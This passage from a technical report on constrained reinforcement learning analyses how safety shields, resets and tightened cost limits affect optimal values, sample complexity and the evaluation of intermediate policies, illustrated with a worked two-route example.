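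A similar calculation works with discounted rewards. Wagener and colleagues give a general formula for the difference between a policy's values in two environments. The formula adds up the one-step differences between the environments, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. M and M_0 differ only in trigger states, so a policy that rarely visits those states has similar values in both.

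The bound limits only how far the best value in M_0 can exceed the best value in M. The best value in M_0 can also be much lower. With κ = 0.12 and τ_0 = 0, it is 0.4 lower in the example, because the optimal policy in M uses the short route, which M_0 does not permit. If the optimal policy in M never enters a trigger state, it is feasible in M_0 and has the same value there, so the best value in M_0 is no lower. How much a safeguard lowers the best value therefore depends largely on how often it would interfere with the optimal policy in M.

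### Ending the episode instead of rescuing the agent

An agent cannot benefit from a rescue if it earns no reward afterwards. In one version of this idea, from *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), the episode ends when the agent exceeds its cost limit, and the agent receives a fixed termination reward. If that reward is low enough, the altered problem and the constrained one have the same optimal value. The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the cost limit applies to each run. Every policy that exceeds the limit therefore triggers termination, and a low enough termination reward makes it worse than any feasible policy. Feasible policies keep their original values because they never trigger termination.

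This equality fails when transitions are random and the limit applies to an average. In the two-route example with κ = 0.05, the best value in M is 5.2. If a fall brings a termination reward of r, "always short" is worth 5.4 + 0.1r. With r = −2, the best value matches the 5.2 in M, but the policy that achieves it is "always short", which falls twice as often as the limit allows. With any r below −4, the long route is best and the value drops to 5. No choice of r gives both the right value and the right policy. The method also ends the episode only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so it offers no protection during a test.

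SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, intervenes before the harm: its backup policy takes over, and the learning algorithm receives the reward of −1 described earlier and nothing more. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an intervention can only reduce a policy's measured value. Let P(π) be the probability that the safeguard would override π at some point in M, with a discount for later steps, and let Ṽ(π) be the value in the altered environment. For every policy,

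P(π) ≤ V_M(π) − Ṽ(π) ≤ (1 + 1/(1 − γ))·P(π).

The left-hand side is the penalty of 1 multiplied by the probability of an intervention. The right-hand side adds 1/(1 − γ), the most reward an agent could have earned if the safeguard had not intervened.

These inequalities also limit how much performance the safeguard costs. Suppose that training finds a policy π̂ whose value in the altered environment is within ε of the best one there. The optimal policy π* loses at most (1 + 1/(1 − γ))·P(π*) in the altered environment, π̂ is at most ε worse than π* there, and π̂ is worth at least as much in M. Since 1 is at most 1/(1 − γ), this gives

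V_M(π*) − V_M(π̂) ≤ 2P(π*)/(1 − γ) + ε.

With γ = 0.99, an agent's return is at most 100. If the probability that the safeguard would override the optimal policy is 1 per cent, the loss is at most 2, plus ε. If the probability is 50 per cent, the bound is 100 and therefore useless. Wagener and colleagues attribute this loss to keeping the agent safe, and expect it with any method based on interventions when the highest rewards are in places the safeguard blocks. They also show that, among the safest intervention rules, the one based on the lowest achievable risk allows the agent to explore the most.

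Even if the altered environment undervalues every policy, its best value can exceed the best feasible value in M, because a policy that is infeasible in M may still have the highest value despite its penalties. SAILR excludes this by requiring that each state where the safeguard would override one action has another action it would not override. Every optimal policy in the altered environment then avoids interventions entirely, so its value there is also its value in M. Its risk in M is at most the backup policy's estimated risk plus the allowance for errors described earlier. If that total is within the limit, the inequality that Turchetta and colleagues claimed for M_0 does hold for SAILR.

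Without the alternative, the safeguard can act too late. Suppose it ends the episode, with a reward of −1, only once the agent is on the ledge, where every action leads to a fall. "Always short" then has a value of 5.4 − 0.1 = 5.3, which is higher than the long route's, so the agent still slips under the best policy. With κ = 0.05, the best feasible value in M is 5.2, so the altered environment's optimal value is again too high.

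If the safeguard instead overrides "short" at the start, the agent can meet the requirement by choosing "long". The best value in the altered environment is now 5. The loss is 0.2, because the optimal policy in M is a coin toss that the safeguard would override half the time. The undiscounted version of the bound allows a loss of 3.2, so this bound can be very loose.

Wagener and colleagues point out that their guarantee needs this requirement as an extra assumption if the backup can do things that the agent can't, as in CISR. One of their experiments suggests that the requirement matters in practice. They trained a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A safeguard that checked only the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the finished policies were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener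 and colleagues think this was probably because the safeguard sometimes left the agent no acceptable action. Safeguards that looked several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe on their own.

The other assumptions are fairly mild. Unsafe states must give no reward and be impossible to leave. The backup policy must be safe from the start of the episode, but it need not be safe from every state. The risk estimates must be roughly consistent from one step to the next. Wagener and colleagues contrast their guarantee with CISR, which they say has no performance guarantee.

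### Shields that lose no optimal policy

A safeguard can restrict the agent without lowering the optimal value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) prove that the best policy under their shield, which allows any mixture of actions within a risk budget, also solves the original constrained problem.

The shield gives each state a budget, the highest probability of reaching D that the agent may still incur. The initial budget is the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses a mixture of actions and assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least β, the lowest risk any policy could achieve from that state, and the average of the new budgets may not exceed the current one. In the two-route example with a limit of 0.05, the ledge needs a budget of 1 and the goal needs none, so the coin toss is still allowed and the best value is still 5.2.

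These rules do not lower the optimal value, because any safe policy can satisfy them. At each point in an episode, the agent can set the budget to the policy's actual risk from there on. That risk is never below β, and its average over the next states equals the current risk. This works even when two risky actions in different states are acceptable separately but not together, because the agent decides where to allocate the budget.

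The theorem requires more knowledge than CISR does. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, and the designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards. The rewards are discounted, but the limit applies to the undiscounted probability of ever reaching D. The best policy may therefore have to depend on the episode's history, so the theorem allows such policies.

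It also assumes exact values of β. With upper estimates, the best value under the shield approaches the true optimum as the estimates improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The two-route example with a limit of zero shows why this condition is needed. If the estimate of β at the start is 0.001 instead of 0, it exceeds the limit and no shield can be built, even though the long route is perfectly safe.

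In the experiments, shielded agents in four grid worlds reached or nearly reached the maximum return of 1 and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. They learned much more slowly than unshielded agents in the two worlds where the direct route crossed lava, so a shield can make the optimal policy harder to find even when it doesn't lower the optimal return.

Stricter shields can lose value even in very simple problems. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best safe policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its expected cost of 0.5 is exactly the limit. A classical shield blocks the costlier action. A budget that must hold on every path also rules it out, because one path costs more than 0.5.

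ProSh uses budgets that hold on average and replaces the known transition probabilities with a learned estimate of the lowest cost achievable after each action. But its guarantees are weaker. The proof that no optimal policy is lost covers only deterministic environments, and the limit on expected cost during training becomes looser as the learned estimate gets worse.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, instead asks when an agent can obey restrictions during training and still learn the best policy for the unrestricted problem. A supervisor permits or blocks each action based on the sequence of moves that led to the current state. Chen proves that this preserves optimality if and only if every action in every non-goal state is allowed after at least one permitted sequence of moves to that state. The result assumes that the environment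 is deterministic and known.

On a four-by-four grid, a ban on two consecutive moves to the right passes this test because the agent can still take every action in every cell, although it may need a detour. A rule that allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down fails. No move down ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there.

Chen's condition requires that the agent be able to try every action in every state, which is too demanding for a safeguard. In a deterministic environment, some of those actions lead into D whenever D is reachable, so a supervisor that keeps the agent out of D must violate the condition, even if no good policy uses the actions it blocks. For safety, the relevant optimum is the best feasible policy, and a safeguard can preserve that optimum without letting the agent try every action.

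## How much optimal value a tighter limit costs

M_0 differs from M in two ways that affect the optimal value. Rescues can raise it, as the previous section showed, and a low tolerance for triggers can reduce it. Keeping the transitions and rewards of M while lowering the limit on falls from κ to κ − δ isolates the effect of the limit. A lower limit does not make a test any safer, but a designer who sets a tolerance needs to know how much optimal value a stricter one loses. So does anyone who tightens a limit so that a policy learned from imperfect data still meets the original one.

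### The best value as a function of the limit

Write C(π) for the expected number of visits to D per episode in M under policy π, and let

v(κ) = the highest V_M(π) among all policies with C(π) ≤ κ.

In the two-route example, an agent that takes the short route with probability x falls with probability 0.1x and earns 5 + 0.4x on average. The best policy has the largest x that the tolerance κ allows, which is 10κ, up to a maximum of 1. Therefore v(κ) = 5 + 4κ for κ between 0 and 0.1, and v(κ) = 5.4 for any larger κ.

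Lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces the best value by 0.12, from 5.2 to 5.08. Lowering it from 0.12 to 0.11 doesn't change the best value, because "always short" is feasible at any limit of 0.1 or more. No policy is feasible if the limit is below zero, because the number of falls can't be negative.

In any CMDP, v never decreases as κ rises, because a policy that meets one limit also meets every looser one. The function is also concave, meaning its graph never bends upwards. Suppose we toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policies for two limits, κ₁ and κ₂. The expected cost of this mixture is at most the average of the two limits, and its value is the average of v(κ₁) and v(κ₂). The best policy for the average limit must be at least as good. A weighted coin gives the same result for any limit in between.

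The optimal value is concave in the limit, so each further tightening by the same amount lowers it at least as much as the last. If the limit in the example starts at 0.15, the first 0.05 of tightening does not change the optimal value, and each further 0.01 lowers it by 0.04.

### The shadow price

Instead of forbidding an agent to exceed the limit, one could charge it for each expected fall. With a price of λ per fall, the agent maximises

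V_M(π) − λ·(C(π) − κ).

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), then there is a value of λ, written λ*, for which the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, feasible or not, equals v(κ). This standard result is called strong duality. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show that λ* is the slope of v.

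Their argument takes two steps. Since no policy can push the Lagrangian above v(κ), every policy satisfies V_M(π) ≤ v(κ) + λ*·(C(π) − κ). If π also meets some other limit κ′, then C(π) is at most κ′, and so

v(κ′) ≤ v(κ) + λ*·(κ′ − κ).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the graph of v at κ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Economists call λ* the shadow price of the constraint because it is the rate at which optimal value falls when the limit is tightened slightly.

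At κ = 0.05 in the example, the shadow price is 4. With a penalty of 4 per fall, the short route yields 5.4 − 0.4 = 5, the same as the long one, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. This is why a termination reward of −4 was the dividing line in the previous section. For limits above 0.1, the shadow price is zero. At exactly 0.1, the graph has a corner, and any value from 0 to 4 is a valid shadow price.

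The Lagrange multiplier at the current limit can underestimate the loss in optimal value from a large change. At κ = 0.12 the multiplier is zero, but lowering the limit to 0.05 reduces the optimal value by 0.2. Applying the inequality once from each end shows that the loss is at least δ times the multiplier at the old limit and at most δ times the multiplier at the new one. Here δ is 0.07 and the multiplier at the new limit is 4, so the loss is between 0 and 0.28.

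### A bound from mixing two policies

A designer seldom knows the shadow price, but can bound the loss using a policy that is safer than necessary. Let π_s be the safest available policy. Its slack ζ is how far it stays below the limit κ, so C(π_s) = κ − ζ. Let π* be the best policy for the limit κ, and suppose the designer tightens the limit by δ ≤ ζ.

Before each episode, choose π_s with probability δ/ζ and π* otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is

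(1 − δ/ζ)·C(π*) + (δ/ζ)·(κ − ζ) ≤ κ − δ,

so it meets the tighter limit. Its value is (1 − δ/ζ)·v(κ) + (δ/ζ)·V_M(π_s). The best policy for the tighter limit is at least this good, which gives

v(κ) − v(κ − δ) ≤ (δ/ζ)·(v(κ) − V_M(π_s)).

In the two-route example, the safest policy is "always long", which has a value of 5 and no falls, so the slack at κ = 0.05 is 0.05. Tightening the limit by 0.03 lowers the optimal value by at most (0.03/0.05) × (5.2 − 5) = 0.12. This bound equals the true loss because v is a straight line between the two policies.

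When the limit tightens from 0.12 to 0.11, the bound on the loss is 0.033, although the true loss is zero. The proof works for any policy that stays at least δ below the limit, with that policy's distance from the limit replacing ζ. "Always short" stays 0.02 below the 0.12 limit and has the optimal value, so using it in the proof gives a bound of zero.

The argument depends on the agent being allowed to randomise its choice at the start. If it can, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.09 reduces the optimal value by 0.04. If it must always make the same choice, it has to abandon the short route, and the optimal value falls by 0.4.

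Mixing policies also gives an upper bound on the value lost by limiting trigger visits. Suppose the best policy in M makes m trigger visits per episode in M_0, where m is more than τ_0, and another policy never triggers the safeguard. Following the best policy with probability τ_0/m and the other policy otherwise reduces the average number of trigger visits to τ_0. In M, this mixture loses a fraction 1 − τ_0/m of the difference between the two policies' values. With κ = 0.05, the optimal coin toss makes 0.0525 trigger visits per episode, so setting τ_0 to 0.02 lowers the optimal value by at most 0.124.

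The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee for a map like Frozen Lake. If the best policy steps on a trigger tile once per episode and τ_0 is 0.1, the mixture keeps only a tenth of that policy's advantage. Another policy may avoid the trigger tiles with little loss of value, but the bound doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

### Why learning algorithms tighten the limit

Many algorithms for constrained problems find the shadow price λ by trial and error. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if the policy's cost is over the limit and lowering it if the cost is under.

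The two-route example shows why such an algorithm tends to end up slightly over the limit. λ starts at 0, and each iteration adds the policy's fall rate minus the limit of 0.05. At first the penalty for falling is small, so the agent always takes the short route and λ rises by 0.05 per iteration. After 80 iterations λ reaches 4, and the agent then alternates between the two routes. No iteration produces the optimal policy, which tosses a coin to choose the route, but picking one of the past policies at random comes close to it. After 1,000 iterations this mixture falls in 5.4 per cent of episodes instead of 5, because the agent always took the short route in the first 80 iterations.

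If the algorithm uses a limit of 0.045 instead, the mixture falls in about 4.9 per cent of episodes. This meets the real limit of 0.05, and the value is about 5.196, only 0.004 below the optimum.

Ding and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for an algorithm that changes the policy gradually. After n iterations, the average shortfall in reward is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√n), and the average violation is at most (2/ζ + 4ζ)/((1 − γ)²√n). Both bounds shrink as n grows but never reach zero. To remove the violation, they tighten the limit by ε, which must be smaller than half the slack. After a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², the average violation is zero and the shortfall in reward is proportional to ε.

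Limited data adds another error, since an algorithm that misjudges the transition probabilities also misjudges the cost of its policy. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, object that most earlier methods return policies that violate the constraints slightly, which could be catastrophic in a power system or a self-driving car. Their algorithm avoids this by solving a tightened problem, and the number of samples it needs to get within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method without violations. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to policies represented by models such as neural networks.

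All three papers bound the value lost by tightening, but their notation differs from this report's. They require a benefit to be at least some threshold, instead of a cost to be at most κ, so they tighten by raising the threshold. Both papers by Bai and co-authors also use κ for the amount of tightening, which this report calls δ.

| Paper | Tightening (δ here) | Slack (ζ here) | Highest possible return | Bound on the loss |
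|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | ε | ξ | 1/(1 − γ) | 2ε/((1 − γ)ξ) |
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | κ | φ | 1 | κ/φ |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | κ | φ | 1/(1 − γ) | κ/((1 − γ)φ), plus an error term |

Each bound has the form δG/ζ, where G is the highest possible return, apart from a factor of 2 in the first row and the error term in the last. The 2021 paper multiplies all values by 1 − γ, so its highest return is 1. The error term in the 2022 paper covers the case where a neural network can't represent the mixed policy exactly.

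The proof in the 2022 paper uses the mixing argument above but drops the safe policy's reward. This makes the bound simpler but sometimes much looser. In the two-route example, with G = 6, tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.02 gives a bound of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is thirty times the true loss.

The loss from tightening was small in the papers' own experiments. Bai and colleagues (2021) simulated a single-server queue with constraints on both service and arrivals, averaging over 200 runs. Rewards were similar with and without tightening, and the tightened policy met both constraints with a margin. Bai and colleagues (2022) used a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. After 7,000 iterations, the ordinary algorithm still violated the constraint, while the tightened one did not and had learned slightly faster. These are small problems, and the loss could be far larger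 in a problem with a high shadow price.

"Zero violation" is also a narrower guarantee in these papers than the term might suggest. Ding and colleagues average the violation over all iterations, so policies that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset policies that violate it. The 2021 guarantee holds on average over the randomness of learning, so a single run may still return an infeasible policy.

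### The price in data

Tightening the limit reduces reward, and keeping that loss small requires more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) calculates how much more. The learner in the paper has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses. It samples every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and runs a primal-dual algorithm on the estimated model.

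They consider two goals, each to be met with high probability. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy must come within ε of the optimal value and may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it must come equally close without exceeding the limit at all. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples needed are:

- relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²);
- strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

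S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, so there are SA transition distributions to estimate. As before, 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. The slack ζ appears only in the strict bound.

When small violations are acceptable, a constraint adds almost nothing to the data needed, because the bound for this relaxed case is the same as the known minimum for problems with no constraint. In this case, Vaswani and colleagues loosen the limit slightly instead of tightening it, so the true optimal policy stays feasible in the estimated model.

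Tightening the constraint by δ can lower the optimal value by up to δG/ζ, so δ must be at most εζ/G to keep the loss within ε. The tightening also has to cover any error in the estimated cost, so the learner must estimate costs to within about εζ/G instead of ε. With G = 1/(1 − γ), replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed bound gives exactly the strict bound. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the slack quadruples the number of samples needed.

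Vaswani and colleagues use a fifth of the tightening to cover error from unfinished optimisation and the rest to cover error in the estimates. Setting the right amount of tightening requires the value of ζ. If ζ is unknown, about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two.

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, using a family of SA + 1 problems that differ only in their transition probabilities in certain states. A small error in the estimated cost can make the optimal policy look infeasible, and the next best policy is much worse. Any algorithm that reliably meets the strict goal must therefore tell these problems apart, which takes as many samples as the strict bound, up to logarithmic factors.

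### When small slack is expensive

Small slack does not always mean a high shadow price. In the two-route example, the price is 4 for every limit between 0 and 0.1, even at κ = 0.001, where the slack is also 0.001. Giving up the short route lowers the value by only 0.4, so the agent never loses much by being careful. If κ = 0.05 and the learner can accept a loss of 0.04, it can tighten the limit by 0.01. Estimating the coin-toss policy's probability of a fall to within 0.01, at two standard errors, takes about 900 trials of the short route.

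Now suppose that the long route also has a 1 per cent chance of a fall but is still worth 5 on average, and that the only harmless option is to stay at the start and earn nothing. With a limit of 0.01, the best policy is "always long" and the slack is 0.01. If the designer lowers the limit to 0.009, the agent must stay at the start in one episode out of ten and loses 0.5 on average, so the shadow price is now 500.

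To keep the loss below 0.04, the learner can tighten the limit by only 0.00008. Estimating a 1 per cent risk to that precision takes about 6.2 million trials, with about 62,000 falls. Even a slight tightening loses a lot of value here because the safest policy is only slightly safer than the best one but far less valuable.

For rare but serious harms, the slack is always small, because costs can't be negative and so the slack can't exceed the limit κ. If κ is 0.001, the factor 1/ζ² in the strict bound is at least a million, although the example above shows that an individual problem may need far less data. If κ is zero, there is no slack, so the limit can't be tightened and these guarantees don't apply.

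### Several constraints and learning without a simulator

Later papers extend these results to other settings. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows d constraints and still uses a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) returns to a single constraint but removes the simulator. Its agent learns online, so it must play whole episodes from the start and can gather data on a distant state only by reaching it. H is the number of steps per episode, called T elsewhere in this report.

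| Setting | Small violations allowed | No violations allowed | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | samples |
| d constraints, simulator (Buckley and colleagues) | dSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | d³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | samples |
| One constraint, online (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | episodes |

The strict bound grows with the cube of the number of constraints, d. A test environment with separate tolerances for soft and hard resets has d = 2, which makes the bound eight times larger than with one constraint, and ten constraints make it a thousand times larger. The bound may be higher than necessary, since the mixing argument gives the same loss for any number of constraints, as long as a single policy stays ζ below all the limits. Buckley and colleagues cite the 2021 result of Bai and co-authors as dSA/((1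 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²), which grows only in proportion to d but depends more heavily on the horizon. With γ = 0.99, this bound is smaller than the strict one once there are more than ten constraints, but its guarantee holds only on average.

The online results have the same structure as those with a simulator. The strict bound is the relaxed one with ε replaced by εζ/H, where H is the highest possible return when each step earns at most 1. Liu and colleagues tighten the limit by ζε/(2H). This lowers the optimal value by at most ε/2 and leaves the other half of the permitted loss for learning errors. For an episode of 100 steps and a slack of 1, ruling out violations multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ζ)² = 10,000.

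Neither online rate can be improved by more than constants and logarithmic factors. The relaxed rate equals the known minimum for unconstrained problems. For the strict rate, Liu and colleagues observe that a learner with a simulator can always use it to generate ordinary episodes, so an online learner needs at least as much data as the best learner with a simulator. They then convert the 2022 lower bound to episodes of fixed length.

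But the agent may cause harm during these episodes, because they take place in the environment itself. To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. It therefore underestimates the danger of unfamiliar actions, and the tighter limit compensates for this only on average. The zero-violation guarantee covers the final policy, which follows a randomly chosen policy from those used during learning. Any of those policies may exceed the limit.

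Keeping every policy safe during learning appears to require still more data. For the method of Bura and co-authors, which starts from a known safe policy, Liu and co-authors report that the total reward lost over K episodes is at most about √(S²AH⁶K) divided by the slack of that policy. Reducing the average loss to ε then takes about S²AH⁶/ε² episodes, divided by the square of the slack. If the known policy is the safest one available, this is SH times the strict online rate. Liu and co-authors attribute at least part of the difference to a loose step in the earlier proof, so safe learning may need fewer episodes than this.

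## The error for a single intermediate policy

Midway through training, a tester has a single, usually poor policy and wants to know its value in M. Comparing the optimal values of the two environments isn't enough to determine this, because the policy may be far from optimal in both.

Even where the inequality of Turchetta and colleagues holds, it does not bound the error for such a policy. We can add a third action at the start of the two-route example, a version of the short route that slips onto the ledge with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. A half-trained agent that always chooses this action earns 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 in M. With κ = 0.12 and τ_0 = 0, the best value is 5 in M_0 and 5.4 in M, so the inequality holds. But in M_0 the safeguard gives the agent a second attempt, which raises its score to 4.2 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 5.46. This is 1.26 more than the policy's value in M, and more than any policy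 can earn in M.

The zero tolerance makes the clumsy policy infeasible in M_0 but leaves its score unchanged, because the definition V̂(π) = V_{M_0}(π) applies to every policy, feasible or not. Turchetta and colleagues write that testing in M_0 underestimates the quality of the teacher's curriculum, and they support this with the inequality between optimal values. That argument could apply only to agents that finish training with an optimal policy, but the teacher also relies on scores from earlier stages, when no agent has an optimal policy.

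### An exact formula

Take any policy π and let p be the probability that an episode contains a trigger state. As in the proof of Proposition 1, split each episode at its first trigger. M and M_0 behave identically up to that point, so p is the same in both. So are the rewards before the first trigger and the states in which it happens. What follows can differ:

- W_0 is the mean reward that π collects in M_0 after the first trigger, including anything it earns after later rescues;
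- W is the mean reward that π would collect in M from the same trigger states, with no safeguard.

Write A for the mean return of episodes without a trigger, and E for the mean reward before the first trigger in the others. Then

V_{M_0}(π) = (1 − p)·A + p·(E + W_0),

V_M(π) = (1 − p)·A + p·(E + W),

and subtracting gives

V_{M_0}(π) − V_M(π) = p·(W_0 − W).

Turchetta and colleagues do not state this formula, but the split comes from their proof. The formula is exact for a single policy, whereas the corrected bound on optimal values replaced W_0 − W with the largest difference possible for any policy.

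The sign of the error depends only on what happens after the trigger. For the clumsy agent, W_0 is 4.2 and W is 0, so the error is 0.3 × 4.2 = 1.26. Suppose instead that the ledge is not always fatal and the agent gets from there to the goal with probability g, so that W = 6g. The reset then overestimates the policy if g is below 0.7, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, and underestimates it if g is higher. On Frozen Lake, a hard reset could easily cause an underestimate, because it sends an agent beside a lake back to the start even when the agent is one step from the goal and would probably have finished without help.

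In the original version of the example, where every ledge visit ends in a fall, an agent that slips with probability q on each attempt has value 6(1 − q) in M and 6(1 − q²) in M_0. The error is the difference, 6q(1 − q). It is zero for an agent that never slips, which needs no second attempt, and for one that always slips, which fails the second attempt too. It reaches its maximum of 1.5 at q = 0.5, where a policy worth 3 in M scores 4.5 in M_0. The error grows with longer episodes, because they allow more attempts. With a horizon of 20 moves, the agent has time for ten, and the same policy scores 5.99, almost as much as a perfect one.

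The formula also assumes that episodes end by the same rules in both environments. In the Lunar Lander experiments of Turchetta and colleagues, the time limit was 500 steps during training and 2,000 in the final tests, and running out of time carried a 100-point penalty. A well-trained agent needed only 150 to 250 steps, but a policy that takes 600 steps to land without triggering the safeguard would fail under the shorter limit and succeed under the longer one.

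### Resetting, stopping or penalising

After a trigger, the safeguard can reset the agent and let the episode continue, as in CISR. The tester can instead stop the run and count only the reward earned so far, or give the whole run a large negative score. Turchetta and colleagues mention a penalty of −2TR_max, where R_max is the largest reward in the environment. With T = 3 and R_max = 6, this is −36.

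The table shows the results of applying each design to the clumsy policy, first with a ledge that is always fatal and then with one from which the agent reaches the goal on half of its visits. In the second case, the policy's true value rises to 4.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 5.1.

| What happens after a slip | Score | Error if the ledge is always fatal (true value 4.2) | Error if half of ledge visits reach the goal (true value 5.1) |
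|---|---|---|---|
| Reset and one more attempt | 5.46 | +1.26 | +0.36 |
| Stop, no further reward | 4.2 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Score the run −36 | −6.6 | −10.8 | −11.7 |

Stopping gives the exact score when the ledge is always fatal, because the agent would have earned nothing more. When some visits end well, stopping leaves out the reward that would have followed, so the score is too low.

The safeguard always acts before the agent can move off the ledge, so the two versions of M produce identical test data. Each design therefore gives both versions the same score, and no way of scoring those data can be right for both. A better estimate needs outside knowledge of what follows a trigger. For example, a tester who knows that half of all ledge visits reach the goal can stop the run and credit it with 3 points, which gives the correct 5.1.

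Without that knowledge, the tester can still give a range. Let V_stop be the stopping score, and suppose that the reward after a trigger is always between L and U. Then

V_stop + p·L ≤ V_M(π) ≤ V_stop + p·U.

For the clumsy policy, with L = 0 and U = 6, the range is 4.2 to 6, which contains both true values. This doesn't require a separate test environment, because the tester can record when the first trigger happened and ignore all later rewards. Wagener and colleagues treat their training data in much the same way, but add a penalty.

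Stopping has an error of −p·W, so it is conservative only if W is at least zero. W is always at least zero when no reward is negative, as in the setting of Wagener and colleagues, so their guarantee also covers intermediate policies. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* proves an equality for optimal policies, which does not apply to intermediate policies in general.

If later rewards can be negative, stopping a run may leave out a loss and make the score too high. If each fall in the original example also subtracted 10 points for repairs, the clumsy policy would be worth 4.2 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2, but its stopping score would still be 4.2. This effect is small on Frozen Lake because each step subtracts only 0.01. On Lunar Lander, stopping a run could leave out the 100-point penalty for running out of time. The tester can make the score conservative again by adding L, the worst possible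 later reward, whenever a run stops.

Stopping also leaves later parts of the task untested. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, a random agent in a simple navigation task visited a much smaller area when touching lava ended the episode. Similarly, if an unfinished policy triggers the safeguard early in most runs, those runs provide little evidence about how it handles the rest of the route.

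These corrections are unnecessary if the safeguard stays on when the policy is deployed, because V_{M_0}(π) is then the value that matters. For this case, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy in the original environment. Turchetta and colleagues instead assume that the interventions are unavailable after training.

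### Two readings of the CISR penalty

Turchetta and colleagues say that the teacher receives −2TR_max if the agent's policy "violates a constraint in M_0 during execution". "During execution" suggests a penalty for each run in which something goes wrong. But the constraints of M_0 limit averages, which a single run can't violate, so the sentence could also mean that the teacher receives −2TR_max for any policy that is infeasible in M_0, while feasible policies keep their ordinary score.

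With a penalty per run, a single trigger makes a run violate the constraint if τ_0 is below 1. The score is then an underestimate for every policy. Suppose that every reward is at most R_max in absolute value. Any run in M then returns at least −TR_max, which is more than the −2TR_max that the teacher assigns to a run with a trigger. Runs without a trigger have the same return in both environments. The argument still works if the teacher adds the penalty to the run's return instead of replacing it. That return is at most TR_max, so the total is at most −TR_max, which a factor smaller than 2 would not guarantee.

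With a penalty per policy, the guarantee holds only at τ_0 = 0, where every policy that ever triggers the safeguard gets the penalty and every other policy has the same value in M and M_0. At τ_0 = 0.12, "always short" is feasible, so it avoids the penalty and scores 5.94, which is 0.54 too high. The clumsy policy makes 0.39 visits per episode, so at the same threshold it gets the penalty and scores −36, about 40 too low. At τ_0 = 0.4 it avoids the penalty and scores 5.46, which is 1.26 too high.

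I think the per-run reading is the better rule for a cautious tester, but it measures reward badly. In an episode of 100 steps with a largest reward of 6, one trigger lowers the score by 1,200 points. A policy that triggers the safeguard in 1 per cent of runs then loses about 12 points on average, twice the reward for reaching the goal, so the score mostly reflects how often the safeguard triggers. The experiments do not show which reading the paper intends, because the teacher scored final policies by their returns in M.

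### Why the safety estimate is firmer

The safety estimate can err only by overstating the violation rate. By the argument behind Proposition 1, the violation rate of π in M is at most p if the trigger set contains all of D. Using p as the estimate counts every episode with a trigger as a fall.

For the clumsy policy, p is 0.3. It falls in 30 per cent of episodes if the ledge is always fatal and in 15 per cent if half of the visits end at the goal. The test overstates the danger in the second case but can't understate it in either. The error in the reward estimate can go either way, since a rescue can raise or lower later reward.

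The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Suppose that 300 independent runs contain no trigger. If the true trigger probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^300. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

At 95 per cent confidence, the trigger rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, and so is the violation rate in M. After n clean runs, the upper bound is about 3/n. It takes 59 clean runs to show that a policy meets a limit of κ = 0.05, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.001. If the safeguard acts in 3 of 300 runs, the upper bound rises to about 2.6 per cent.

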